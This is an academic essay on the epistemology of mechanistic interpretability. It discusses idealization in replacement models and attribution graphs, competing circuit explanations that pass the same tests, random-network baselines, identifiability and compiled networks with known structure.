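Shared structure would explain why a mechanistic model's conclusions come true, but researchers often use mechanistic models that they know differ from the network. Some differences are abstractions, which leave details out. Hypothesis A, for example, omits the number of neurons that make up the site L. Idealization means deliberately stating something false. For example, a researcher might find that L carries x + y + 0.05z but still write "L carries x + y" because the simpler claim is easier to use. An error is a false claim that its author believes, as hypothesis B would be in this network.

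The statement "L carries x + y" is an idealization if the researcher has measured the extra 0.05z, but an error if she hasn't noticed it. An abstraction can also lead to error when someone assumes that a part missing from the mechanistic model is missing from the network.

Ignoring the 0.05z term doesn't affect predictions of ordinary sums if the network rounds its result to the nearest whole number, because z is at most 9 and the term is therefore at most 0.45. But if the researcher multiplies the activation at L by ten, the term can reach 4.5, and her prediction can be wrong by several units. Whether a false assumption is harmless therefore depends on the conclusion drawn from it. She could work this out because she had measured the term she was ignoring.

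### Replacing the MLPs

Replacement models idealize on a much larger scale. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built them for two language networks, an 18-layer research network and the company's commercial Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the MLPs and kept the attention heads.

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder replaces a computation. It takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, again using only a few active features at a time. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. At layer 3, for example,

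a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where x₃ is the residual stream at that layer, a₁ to a₃ are the feature activations at the first three layers, and the Es and Ds are tables of learned weights. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training brings ŷ₃ close to the MLP's true output and penalises the transcoder for using many features.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) still uses cross-layer transcoders and explains their advantage. Transcoders trained separately on each layer tend to find the same feature in layer after layer. The paper treats these repeats as one underlying computation, which a cross-layer transcoder can represent with one feature.

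The largest transcoders gave these results:

| | 18-layer network | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error (normalised) | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

When the replacement model of the 18-layer network ran on its own, its most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the network completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the two models would presumably agree more often on easier text. Errors accumulate because each layer of the replacement model takes the approximate outputs of earlier layers as its input.

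### Making the outputs match

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model in two ways. They add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token, so that

MLP output = reconstruction + error.

They also fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at the values they had when the original network ran on the prompt. Attention patterns determine how much each token's position draws on earlier ones. The resulting local replacement model matches all the original's activations and outputs exactly.

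This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder whose features were always zero would also match perfectly, because the error term would then be the whole MLP output.

With attention and rescaling fixed, features affect one another in a simple way:

effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

An attribution graph displays these effects as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph doesn't explain where they come from. Researchers then remove the less influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They also group related features by hand into "supernodes".

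*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". The graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The paper also reports signs of a shortcut operating alongside these two steps.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave the researchers "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and says that the published cases are successes. The estimate shows how often the researchers found the method useful, but they could find a graph satisfying even if it was wrong.

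### Agreement with the original network

Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by intervening in the original network. They settled their labels and groups before measuring the effects. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku output other state capitals, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate step about the state.

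Agreement was rougher in arithmetic. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues' graph has separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, so only the last digit went wrong, as the graph suggests. The graph did not indicate what the new digit would be. Adding 9 to itself would explain the 8, but by the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have made Haiku add 6 to itself and answer 92. It answered 91.

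The way these interventions work guarantees some agreement with the graph. The experimenters calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance and hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effect of one feature on another has to agree with the graph up to that layer. If feature A activates B and B activates C in the graph, suppressing A may weaken B automatically, and only the effects on C and the output are a real test. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the output.

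The experimenters' choices also made effects easier to find. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values because setting them to zero had too little effect. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

Their more systematic tests used fewer such choices. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original network and compared the effects. One layer later, these had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

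Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these effects and much worse at predicting their size. A lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that a transcoder gives a better account of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed rescaling factors caused the errors in size.

### Fleisher's defence of false explanations

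*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) compares explanations that work differently from the network to idealized scientific models, in reply to some critics who think such explanations can only be rationalizations. Its main example is LIME, a method for explaining a single decision, such as a refused loan. LIME makes many slightly altered versions of the application and has the network classify each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most importance to the versions closest to the original. The weights in this sum indicate which parts of the application mattered.

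Fleisher sets out the critics' argument as follows:

1. The explanation computes a different function from the network.
2. Its answers don't always match the network's.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because many good scientific models have the same defects. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as if they didn't interact. A model of why vampire bats share food with unsuccessful hunters assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. People still learn something about gases and bats from these models. Sullivan compared networks with idealized models of the world, whereas Fleisher treats the network as the thing being modeled.

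He suggests three signs that a falsehood is an idealization rather than a mere distortion. It may make the model simple enough to understand. It may mark something as unimportant by giving it an obviously false value, such as zero. Or it may suppress a real influence so that people can see another causal pattern more clearly, as the assumptions about bats do.

Fixed attention patterns fit the last description. Attention affects the answer, but holding it fixed lets researchers study how the network used the information it had gathered. Error terms don't fit any of the three as well. They stand for what the transcoder failed to explain, and researchers have no general reason to think that is unimportant.

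Fleisher grants that a mistake can also make a model simpler, so he counts these signs as evidence only when the model also predicts well and has the other virtues scientists look for. Even then, the signs don't show which falsehoods in a particular explanation are harmless. If LIME wrongly gave income a weight of zero, the explanation would be just as simple as if zero were correct, and would flag income as unimportant just as clearly. The signs also don't show which method is right when LIME and a similar method, SHAP, disagree about which inputs mattered most to the same decision, as Fleisher reports they can.

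He replies to the remaining doubts by saying that scientists are in much the same position with bat evolution and climate, which they also understand only through imperfect models. This answers the claim he set out to refute, that false explanations can never provide understanding. But LIME is meant to show which inputs mattered, and nobody needs to believe that the network computes LIME's weighted sum. A mechanistic model also makes claims about the steps between input and output, so an error about those steps is harder to excuse.

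### Finding out which falsehoods are harmless

Researchers can sometimes show that a model's false assumption is harmless without knowing the true mechanism. They state the conclusion they care about, measure what the approximation misses, then replace the false assumption with a different one. If the conclusion still follows, it doesn't depend on the original assumption.

Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph merges into features at the first layer. Copenhagen features could help produce the answer in both graphs, but the number of steps differs. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph hides. If the original network does this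 too, merging the repeated features leaves out part of its mechanism. Other researchers can run such comparisons on networks with public weights, using the software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

Researchers can also measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt when they used a cross-layer transcoder, and 37% when they used per-layer transcoders. In each case, the rest of the influence came from error terms.

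However, even a small error term may contain the mechanism of interest. Suppose a transcoder for the adding network has a feature for x but none for y. On the input (9, 1, 3), L should carry 10. The transcoder supplies 9 and the error term supplies 1, so the output is still 13. The error is only a tenth of the activation, but the graph has no arrow from y to L, because everything the network does with y is in the error term. If the researcher changes y to 8 and keeps the error term fixed, the local replacement model still gives 13, whereas the network gives 20.

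Ameisen and colleagues had a similar problem when they studied why the network refused a request in scrambled spelling for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal. An error term can also make a negative result hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku had features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

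Varying one assumption doesn't test the assumptions that all the variants share. The cross-layer and per-layer graphs both hold attention patterns fixed. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" with the answer "Sally". It doesn't show that the network attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, which is the main point of the induction circuit. Using a different transcoder wouldn't reveal this either. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the label of the correct option but didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year.

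Ameisen and colleagues held attention fixed during their interventions, so even if the network responded as their model predicted, this couldn't show that fixing attention was harmless. Researchers could test that by repeating an intervention and letting the network recompute its attention. If the result stayed the same, fixing attention was harmless for that conclusion. They can run this test without knowing the true mechanism, as long as they realise they have made the assumption. The assumption that only active features matter is easier to overlook. Haiku has features for declining to answer, which familiar names suppress. Haiku answers partly because these features are inactive, but a graph of active features leaves them out.

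### Models that are probably wrong

The forum post *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models* recommends using specific mechanistic models even to people who expect them to be false. Its example is whether AI systems will use explicit search internally or do something stranger. "Something stranger" is more likely to be true, but it predicts almost nothing. A specific model can make accurate predictions despite being wrong, and the post argues that people can be more confident in a prediction when several independent models agree on it.

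This is good advice for someone who needs an experiment to run. But agreement between models supports their shared prediction more than it supports any of the models. For example, hypotheses A, B and C all predicted 12 in one interchange test on the adding network. If we think one of them is probably right, 12 is a safe prediction, but their agreement doesn't help us choose between them.

One commenter on the post argues that a model's details matter less when the possible outcomes are limited. Training forces a system to achieve its objective, so many different mechanisms would lead to similar behaviour. The far future is much less constrained, and plausible models of it make very different predictions. By the same reasoning, agreement between wrong models should be stronger evidence about a network's trained behaviour than about its internal steps, which training constrains less directly.

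### Human categories

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, argue that abstraction imposes human categories on a network. People supply the labels, groups and boundaries that make an attribution graph readable. Pafla and colleagues warn of what the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls inscription errors, in which researchers impose their assumptions on a system and then mistake them for discoveries about it. They also say that about 35% of prompts give interpretable graphs, although Lindsey and colleagues' own estimate is about a quarter.

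Ameisen and colleagues' results give some support to this worry. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. A box labelled "say 'during'" would therefore combine several narrower features that researchers had decided to treat as one. Ameisen and colleagues also mistook a feature that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that responds to any sum ending in 5. They could correct this label by checking every two-digit sum. Labels in other domains are harder to check, and many labels for sparse autoencoder features have failed ablation tests.

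Pafla and colleagues also consider what explanations let people do. Their example is a clinic that uses a simple score to decide which patients to fast-track. A nurse can see that a positive blood test adds one point and how that affects the decision. An attribution graph of a chat assistant gives her nothing comparable to adjust. That is a reasonable complaint about explanations for users, but a graph can be accurate without being useful to a nurse.

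The worry about imposed categories bears more directly on accuracy, though it doesn't make every result an artefact. Researchers decided which features to call "Texas", but their decision didn't make Haiku answer "Sacramento" when they replaced those features. The experiment is evidence that the group carries information about the state, but it doesn't show that the network uses the group as a unit or that the researchers included the right features. They could test their choice by adding features to the group, removing others, and comparing the group with random groups of the same size. If many different groupings worked equally well, the researchers would have no reason to attribute theirs to the network.

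## Rival models that pass the same tests

If a network has only a few neurons, a computer can try every possible grouping of its components and count how many work equally well. Researchers who have done this usually find many. Their results bear on underdetermination, an old problem in the philosophy of science in which the available evidence fits several theories that cannot all be true.

### The argument

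Applied to mechanistic models, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Mechanistic models that contradict each other can pass the same tests.
2. Those tests are all the evidence there is.
3. So passing the tests does not show which model represents the network accurately.

Someone who had only checked the adding network's sums would be in this position with hypotheses A and B.

The second premise may mean that researchers have no other evidence yet, in which case the next experiment could distinguish the rival models, as interchange interventions did for A and B. Or it may mean that no possible experiment would distinguish them. That would make the conclusion permanent, but it is much harder to establish, because nobody can list every possible experiment on a large network.

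The argument also assumes that test results are the only grounds for choosing between models. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, so a complete argument must explain why simplicity is an unreliable guide here.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem already supports the first premise if researchers may use any alignment map, since every algorithm for the task then passes. But few people would accept arbitrary maps, so it matters whether rival models also pass more ordinary tests.

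### Listing every candidate

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. The networks learned Boolean functions, which take and return only zeros and ones. One of these is XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The search followed two strategies that are both common in the field:

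- **Where, then what.** Find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, then work out what its parts compute.
- **What, then where.** Write down an algorithm for the task, then look for a place in the activations that responds to interventions as the algorithm requires. Causal abstraction works this way.

In one XOR network, the first strategy found 85 circuits that passed, with an average of 535.8 acceptable interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 circuit-interpretation pairs. The second strategy added 159 explanations. A different network had 59 circuits and 114,230 interpretations. For that network, the second strategy rejected 52 of 56 candidate formulas, but the other 4 all aligned with it.

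It is easier to see how one circuit can have several interpretations in an invented example. Suppose that a network computes XOR with two neurons, m and n, and outputs 1 whenever m + n is between 2 and 4:

| Input | m | n | m + n | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

According to one researcher, m represents whether either input is 1 (m is then at least 1), n represents whether both are (n is then 3), and the network computes "either, but not both". Another researcher gives the two neurons the opposite roles. Both interpretations fit every row of the table.

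Interchange interventions show that both interpretations are wrong. If the researchers run the network on (0, 0) but give m the value it has on (1, 1), the output is 1, which only the first interpretation predicts. If they instead give m the value it has on (1, 0), the output is 0, which only the second predicts. The network uses the sizes of m and n, which neither interpretation includes.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the size of the networks and trained some of them on several functions at once. They describe the evidence against a unique explanation as overwhelming in all cases. In a network that classified handwritten digits, 3,209 circuits passed the tests. Choosing the smallest circuit still left many tied, and even networks with random weights had many explanations.

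These counts are good evidence for the first premise, but the premise requires that the rivals contradict each other, and we can't tell from a count of 45,543 how many do. The tests were also only the ones that researchers commonly use, so other tests might distinguish some of the rivals.

### Looking for a tie-breaker

In "Which Circuit is it?", a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous author unruly abstractions looks for such tests using networks that compute logic functions like XOR. Each network has two hidden layers of two to four neurons. The author lists every subcircuit of each network, meaning every choice of neurons and connections to keep, and checks which ones still give the right answers.

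In an XOR network with two neurons per layer, several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs. Choosing the smallest still left more than one candidate, because some had the same number of connections in different arrangements. Two of them, subcircuits 34 and 44, remained tied after further tests with noisy inputs and with larger numbers, such as (0, 10), for which the answer should still be 1. With noise around the input (0, 0), subcircuit 44 seemed to follow the network's raw output more closely, but subcircuit 34 agreed more often with the network's final answer.

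The differences were clearer in a second network, trained without noise. Subcircuit 44 coped better with noise than subcircuit 47 but did worse on the larger numbers. With some kinds of noise, a subcircuit gave better answers than the whole network, which makes it a poor account of the network because it doesn't reproduce the network's mistakes.

The third post, *poking and editing the circuits*, turns to interventions. According to the fourth, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, these helped distinguish the better subcircuit, but the author then tried another kind of comparison, hoping for a more definite answer. The tie therefore held only for tests of inputs and outputs, which fits the weaker reading of the second premise. However, the networks are tiny, and it would be risky to assume that interventions will help as much in large ones.

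### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and a deeper one. The paper's equivalent of the dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Earlier studies had used probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction to find plausible explanations in such networks.

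The paper's own experiments compare probes on trained networks with probes on random ones. In one, the researchers trained a probe at each layer of BERT, an early language network, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained network. A statistical test could not distinguish it from the probes on the random copies at any layer, although the later layers showed an upward trend.

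Random layers preserve some of the information in their input. If a review contains the word "wonderful", some trace of the word will probably reach the last layer even without training. In a similar experiment on parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than random ones.

A third experiment gave a more favourable result. It tested how well a linear probe on a Pythia network could predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. At the input, before any layer had processed the names, the probe explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end, whereas trained layers raised it slightly. The probe did clearly better on the final layers of the trained network than on random ones, so training had added something to what the input already contained.

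The statistical test is simple. A researcher applies her method to the trained network and to a number of random ones, then calculates

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + random networks tried).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small comparison can meet the usual 0.05 threshold. A researcher can also randomise only part of the network, or rotate its activations, which takes little computing power.

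Passing this test shows that training produced whatever the method detects, but it doesn't help choose between two explanations of the trained network. A and B might both fit the trained adding network better than any random one, since L matters under both. For this reason, the paper calls correcting dead-salmon results a low bar.

### An explanation as an estimate

The deeper problem, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is that common methods ask for an explanation that the data do not determine. Its proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate, like an estimate of a drug's effect, and to say exactly what it estimates. Three choices define the task:

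- a hypothesis space, which contains the explanations a researcher will consider;
- a distribution over causal questions, which says what the explanation must answer and how much each question counts; and
- an error measure, which says how bad a wrong answer is.

The error of an explanation e is then

error(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D is the error measure. The best explanation is the one with the lowest error. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error, apart from harmless relabellings. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case, equal to 1 minus this error when every question is an interchange intervention and each wrong answer counts as 1.

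The adding network shows how much depends on the first two choices. Suppose hypothesis A is true. Hypothesis C is, as before, that L carries x + z. Let S be the hypothesis that L carries x and y separately and the network adds them later.

| Hypothesis space | Questions | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | What is the sum? | A, B and C tie |
| A, B, C | What is the output after a random interchange at L? | A |
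| A, B, C, S | The same | A and S tie |
| A, B, C, S | The same, and does L have the same activation on (1, 4, 0) and (2, 3, 0)? | A |

When at least one candidate answers every question correctly, more questions can rule out perfect candidates but can't add any. A researcher therefore can't make her answer unique by asking fewer questions. Adding a hypothesis, however, can create a tie, so she can make her answer unique by leaving out S. The framework allows this as long as she reports that she considered three hypotheses, so that readers can look for a fourth.

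When several explanations tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of whichever one the method happened to return. It also recommends reporting the lowest error. If even the best candidate gets many questions wrong, as both interpretations of m and n would, the hypothesis space probably doesn't contain an accurate account.

Rival models can pass the same tests for two main reasons, which need different remedies. First, a probe can fit the same data in many ways, and the usual remedy is to allow fewer or simpler hypotheses. Second, a network may have several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour, so interventions can support more than one model.

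The smallest example of rival models passing the same tests is a network with an input of 0 or 1 and two internal nodes, left and right, that both copy the input. The output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher looks for a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero.

| Circuit | Output correct with the rest at zero? | Also correct when she sets either node to 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither node | no | no |
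| Left only | yes | no |
| Right only | yes | no |
| Both nodes | yes | yes |

Three circuits pass the ordinary test. Preferring the smallest leaves two, which are mirror images of each other, so simplicity can't separate them. This preference also rules out the third circuit, the only one that passes the second test. The right-only circuit fails that test because when the input is 0 and a researcher sets the left node to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit would output 0.

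Choosing the simpler of two rival models can be a mistake. Training doesn't generally penalise a network for having a spare pathway, so a researcher who always prefers the smaller circuit will miss one when it exists. The second test works in this example because whoever runs it knows which nodes to change. In a large network, a spare pathway may operate only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

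### Rivals that can both be true

In this network, either the left node or the right node is enough to produce the behaviour. The left-only and right-only circuits contradict each other only if researchers make the stronger claim that the network uses only the node in their circuit, which is false for both circuits.

The same distinction applies to the 85 circuits in the XOR network. The claim "these parts can compute XOR by themselves" can be true of all 85, but "this is how the network computes XOR" can be true of at most one, so underdetermination arises only for the second claim. Researchers who find a circuit by ablating everything else have evidence for the first claim, but they often state the second.

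Accounts at different levels of detail can also be true together. "The network adds the first two numbers and then the third" is compatible with a description at L of each neuron. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a saying that people can interpret a network only at some scale of precision, and add that they also have to choose how to measure precision. Someone who wants to steer a network roughly can use a coarser account than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

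One reply to the underdetermination argument is therefore to accept that a network can have several accurate mechanistic models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives this reply and denies that a network has a single correct explanation. But it adds that once someone chooses the hypotheses, questions and error measure, the network determines which explanation does best.

This reply deals with compatible rivals but doesn't help choose between A and B, which describe the same site at the same level of detail. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, but people who want to understand it may. A tie can be a problem even for prediction. Subcircuits 44 and 47 agreed on all four ordinary inputs but behaved differently elsewhere, so someone who kept both would not know which to rely on for an unusual input.

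### Stating the assumptions

Another reply is to add and state assumptions that leave only one answer. Economists commonly do this when they make causal claims. They still argue about the assumptions, but readers can see which ones a claim depends on.

Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu recommend the same practice for interpretability in *Position* (May 2026), the paper that warned about parallel and dormant pathways. They checked ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some assumptions. Five papers used a good test score to support a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three more did so in part. The other two distinguished the score from the assumptions, and both were about flaws in existing methods.

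Lin and Liu chose the ten papers themselves, and only one person coded them, so the numbers are not an estimate of how common the problem is. All ten papers date from 2023 or 2024, and practice may have changed since. A larger check of 30 papers also found no section on assumptions, but its two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found one in the main text. They also agreed only 57% of the time on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions.

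The recommendation doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions with reasons for believing them, say what would count against each one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. For hypothesis A, the list might include these:

- Replacing the activation at L does not switch on a pathway that is normally inactive.
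- The rest of the network handles the replaced activation as it would handle a natural one.
- The alignment map does none of the adding itself.

Stating an assumption lets other people test it. Many claims about sparse autoencoder features depend on the assumption that the dictionary recovers the network's own features. Lin and Liu describe a 2025 study that trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same network and found that the smaller one lacked about a third of the larger one's features. This is evidence against the assumption, but readers of papers that relied on it without stating it had no warning that the conclusions were at risk.

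Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add that researchers should match each claim to the evidence it needs. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, with a network's refusals as the example:

| Question | What a good answer supports |
|---|---|
| Do these activations predict refusal? | Someone can read off refusal at this layer |
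| Does changing them change how often the network refuses? | The change affects refusal under the conditions tested |
| On this particular prompt, which the network answered, would changing them have made it refuse? | The change would have worked in this case |

None of the three shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues consider questions of the third kind largely unverifiable without controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for a specific change to the activations. A researcher can rerun the network on the same prompt with the change in place, whereas a doctor can't go back a week and give a patient a different drug. It is harder to know whether the change altered only refusal.

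Joshi and colleagues argue that what researchers can identify in a network depends on what they can do to it. They compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. Similarly, if a text's topic and sentiment always change together in the available data, no analysis of those data can separate a feature for topic from a feature for sentiment. Researchers can then narrow the possible explanations to a group, but cannot determine which one in the group is correct.

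An assumption can narrow the candidates to one model and still be false. A researcher could assume that the network in the last example has exactly one pathway and that it runs through the left node. She would then have a unique answer and would have disclosed the assumptions behind it, but the answer would be wrong. Assumptions solve the problem only when separate evidence supports them, and getting that evidence requires experiments.

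### More kinds of evidence

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for moving from experiments to claims about mechanism. Each concerns a different gap in the evidence:

1. Treat the choice of what to study (neurons, features, circuits or larger patterns) as a hypothesis, and check whether another level explains the behaviour better.
2. Distinguish information that is present in the activations from information that the network uses.
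3. Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does.
4. After assigning roles to several components, find out how they depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and networks, and use it to reconsider the original choice of what to study.

Every measurement brings in its own assumptions, so for all five, researchers should first ask how much a result depends on the way they obtained it.

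Their example of the fourth principle involves an ambiguity much like the one between the left and right nodes. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons are active in both halves of a motor area of its brain. Each half might sustain its own activity, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover in the time available. Together, the results suggested that either half could sustain the activity and restore it in the other, a conclusion that neither experiment would have supported alone.

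The fifth principle is useful because some results are more stable than others. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which separately trained sparse autoencoders produced different individual features, but the features together covered much the same directions in the activations. In other studies, the components of a circuit changed during training while the algorithm stayed roughly constant. Claims about the shared directions or the algorithm therefore have better support than claims about individual features or components. But stability across networks is not the same as accuracy about one of them, because a network may have learned a method that no other copy shares. A mechanistic model of that network should describe that method.

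More kinds of evidence make it harder for a wrong model to survive. S passed every interchange test at L that A passed, but it failed when someone compared the activations on two inputs. However, the principles set no stopping point, and Hu and colleagues describe a process that researchers repeat rather than finish. There may always be a rival that nobody has thought of. A researcher can still report which rivals she has excluded and how, which is often what other people need to know.

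### Whether there is one structure to find

In the usual underdetermination argument, one of the rival models may be accurate, but the evidence can't show which. Someone could go further and deny that a network has any structure for a mechanistic model to represent accurately.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the opposite view, which they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis. It holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. Their reasoning is roughly this:

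1. The world has regularities, and training data inherit them.
2. A network that does well on new data has picked up some of these regularities, and structure forms inside it as it does so.
3. Where there is structure, a description can be much shorter than a list of everything the system does. The equation of a pendulum, for instance, replaces a long table of positions.
4. So an account of the network can be right or wrong about that structure, and need not be just a plausible story that fits the outputs.

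They call the ideal account of this structure the network's ur-explanation and argue that there is only one. The more closely a researcher's explanation matches it step by step, the more faithful the explanation is. Gauderis and colleagues also use "faithful" in this explanatory sense. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it refers to things that are really in the network, traces an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and is falsifiable, so predicting well isn't enough.

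The argument gives a good reason to expect structure in a network that generalises, but not to expect that only one short description will fit. The small adding network with two neurons, for example, could be described by the neurons themselves, a and b, or by their sum and difference, u and v. Both descriptions are short and match the activations exactly, and each can be calculated from the other. One could prefer the first because a and b are the actual neurons, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi can't easily do so, because they hold that a network's important variables are generally not its neurons. They also accept that explanations depend on the interpreter's concepts and goals. Someone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, has already assumed that features are directions and that few are active at once.

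A description can be accurate without being the only accurate one. The two descriptions are compatible, and the weights determine what each quantity carries. We can say that A and B can't both be right once we agree on which site L is and what it means for a site to carry a sum.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's other main claim is the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this is true. It is separate from their first claim because a network could have a definite structure that is too complicated or alien for anyone to follow. A shorter description of that structure would not necessarily be easier to understand.

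Some evidence supports the conjecture and some counts against it. The Fourier method for modular addition looked strange at first, but researchers came to understand it in detail. However, Anthropic's researchers found attribution graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, although better tools might raise that figure. If the conjecture is false for some behaviour, every account of it that people can understand will be wrong or leave out a great deal. A search among readable algorithms would still return the best of them, and the main sign that something was missing would be that algorithm's error, which a permissive alignment map could eliminate.

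*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that people who believe in one true algorithm still need evidence that singles it out, so they should care about identifiability as much as anyone. The disagreement over whether one exists matters more when two models remain tied after every test anyone can think of. A believer in one true structure will keep looking for another experiment. In the network with left and right nodes, this search would reveal that both pathways are present. Someone deciding between a and b or u and v would have nothing left to discover.

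## Networks with known answers and certified claims

Researchers can test an interpretability method on a network they built themselves, because they already know how that network works. If the method finds the mechanism they put there, they trust it on networks whose structure is unknown. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, compare interpretability research without this test to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

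### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. A person writes the program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what transformers can do. An operation on a single position becomes an MLP, and one that moves information between positions becomes an attention head. Each variable gets a separate part of the residual stream.

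One of Lindner and colleagues' programs calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, at each position in a text. For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP sets a variable to 1 wherever the token is x and to 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages that variable over the positions so far. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 encode the input, one holds the variable for x and one holds the fraction. Anyone who trains a probe on this network, or searches it for a circuit, can check the result against this known structure.

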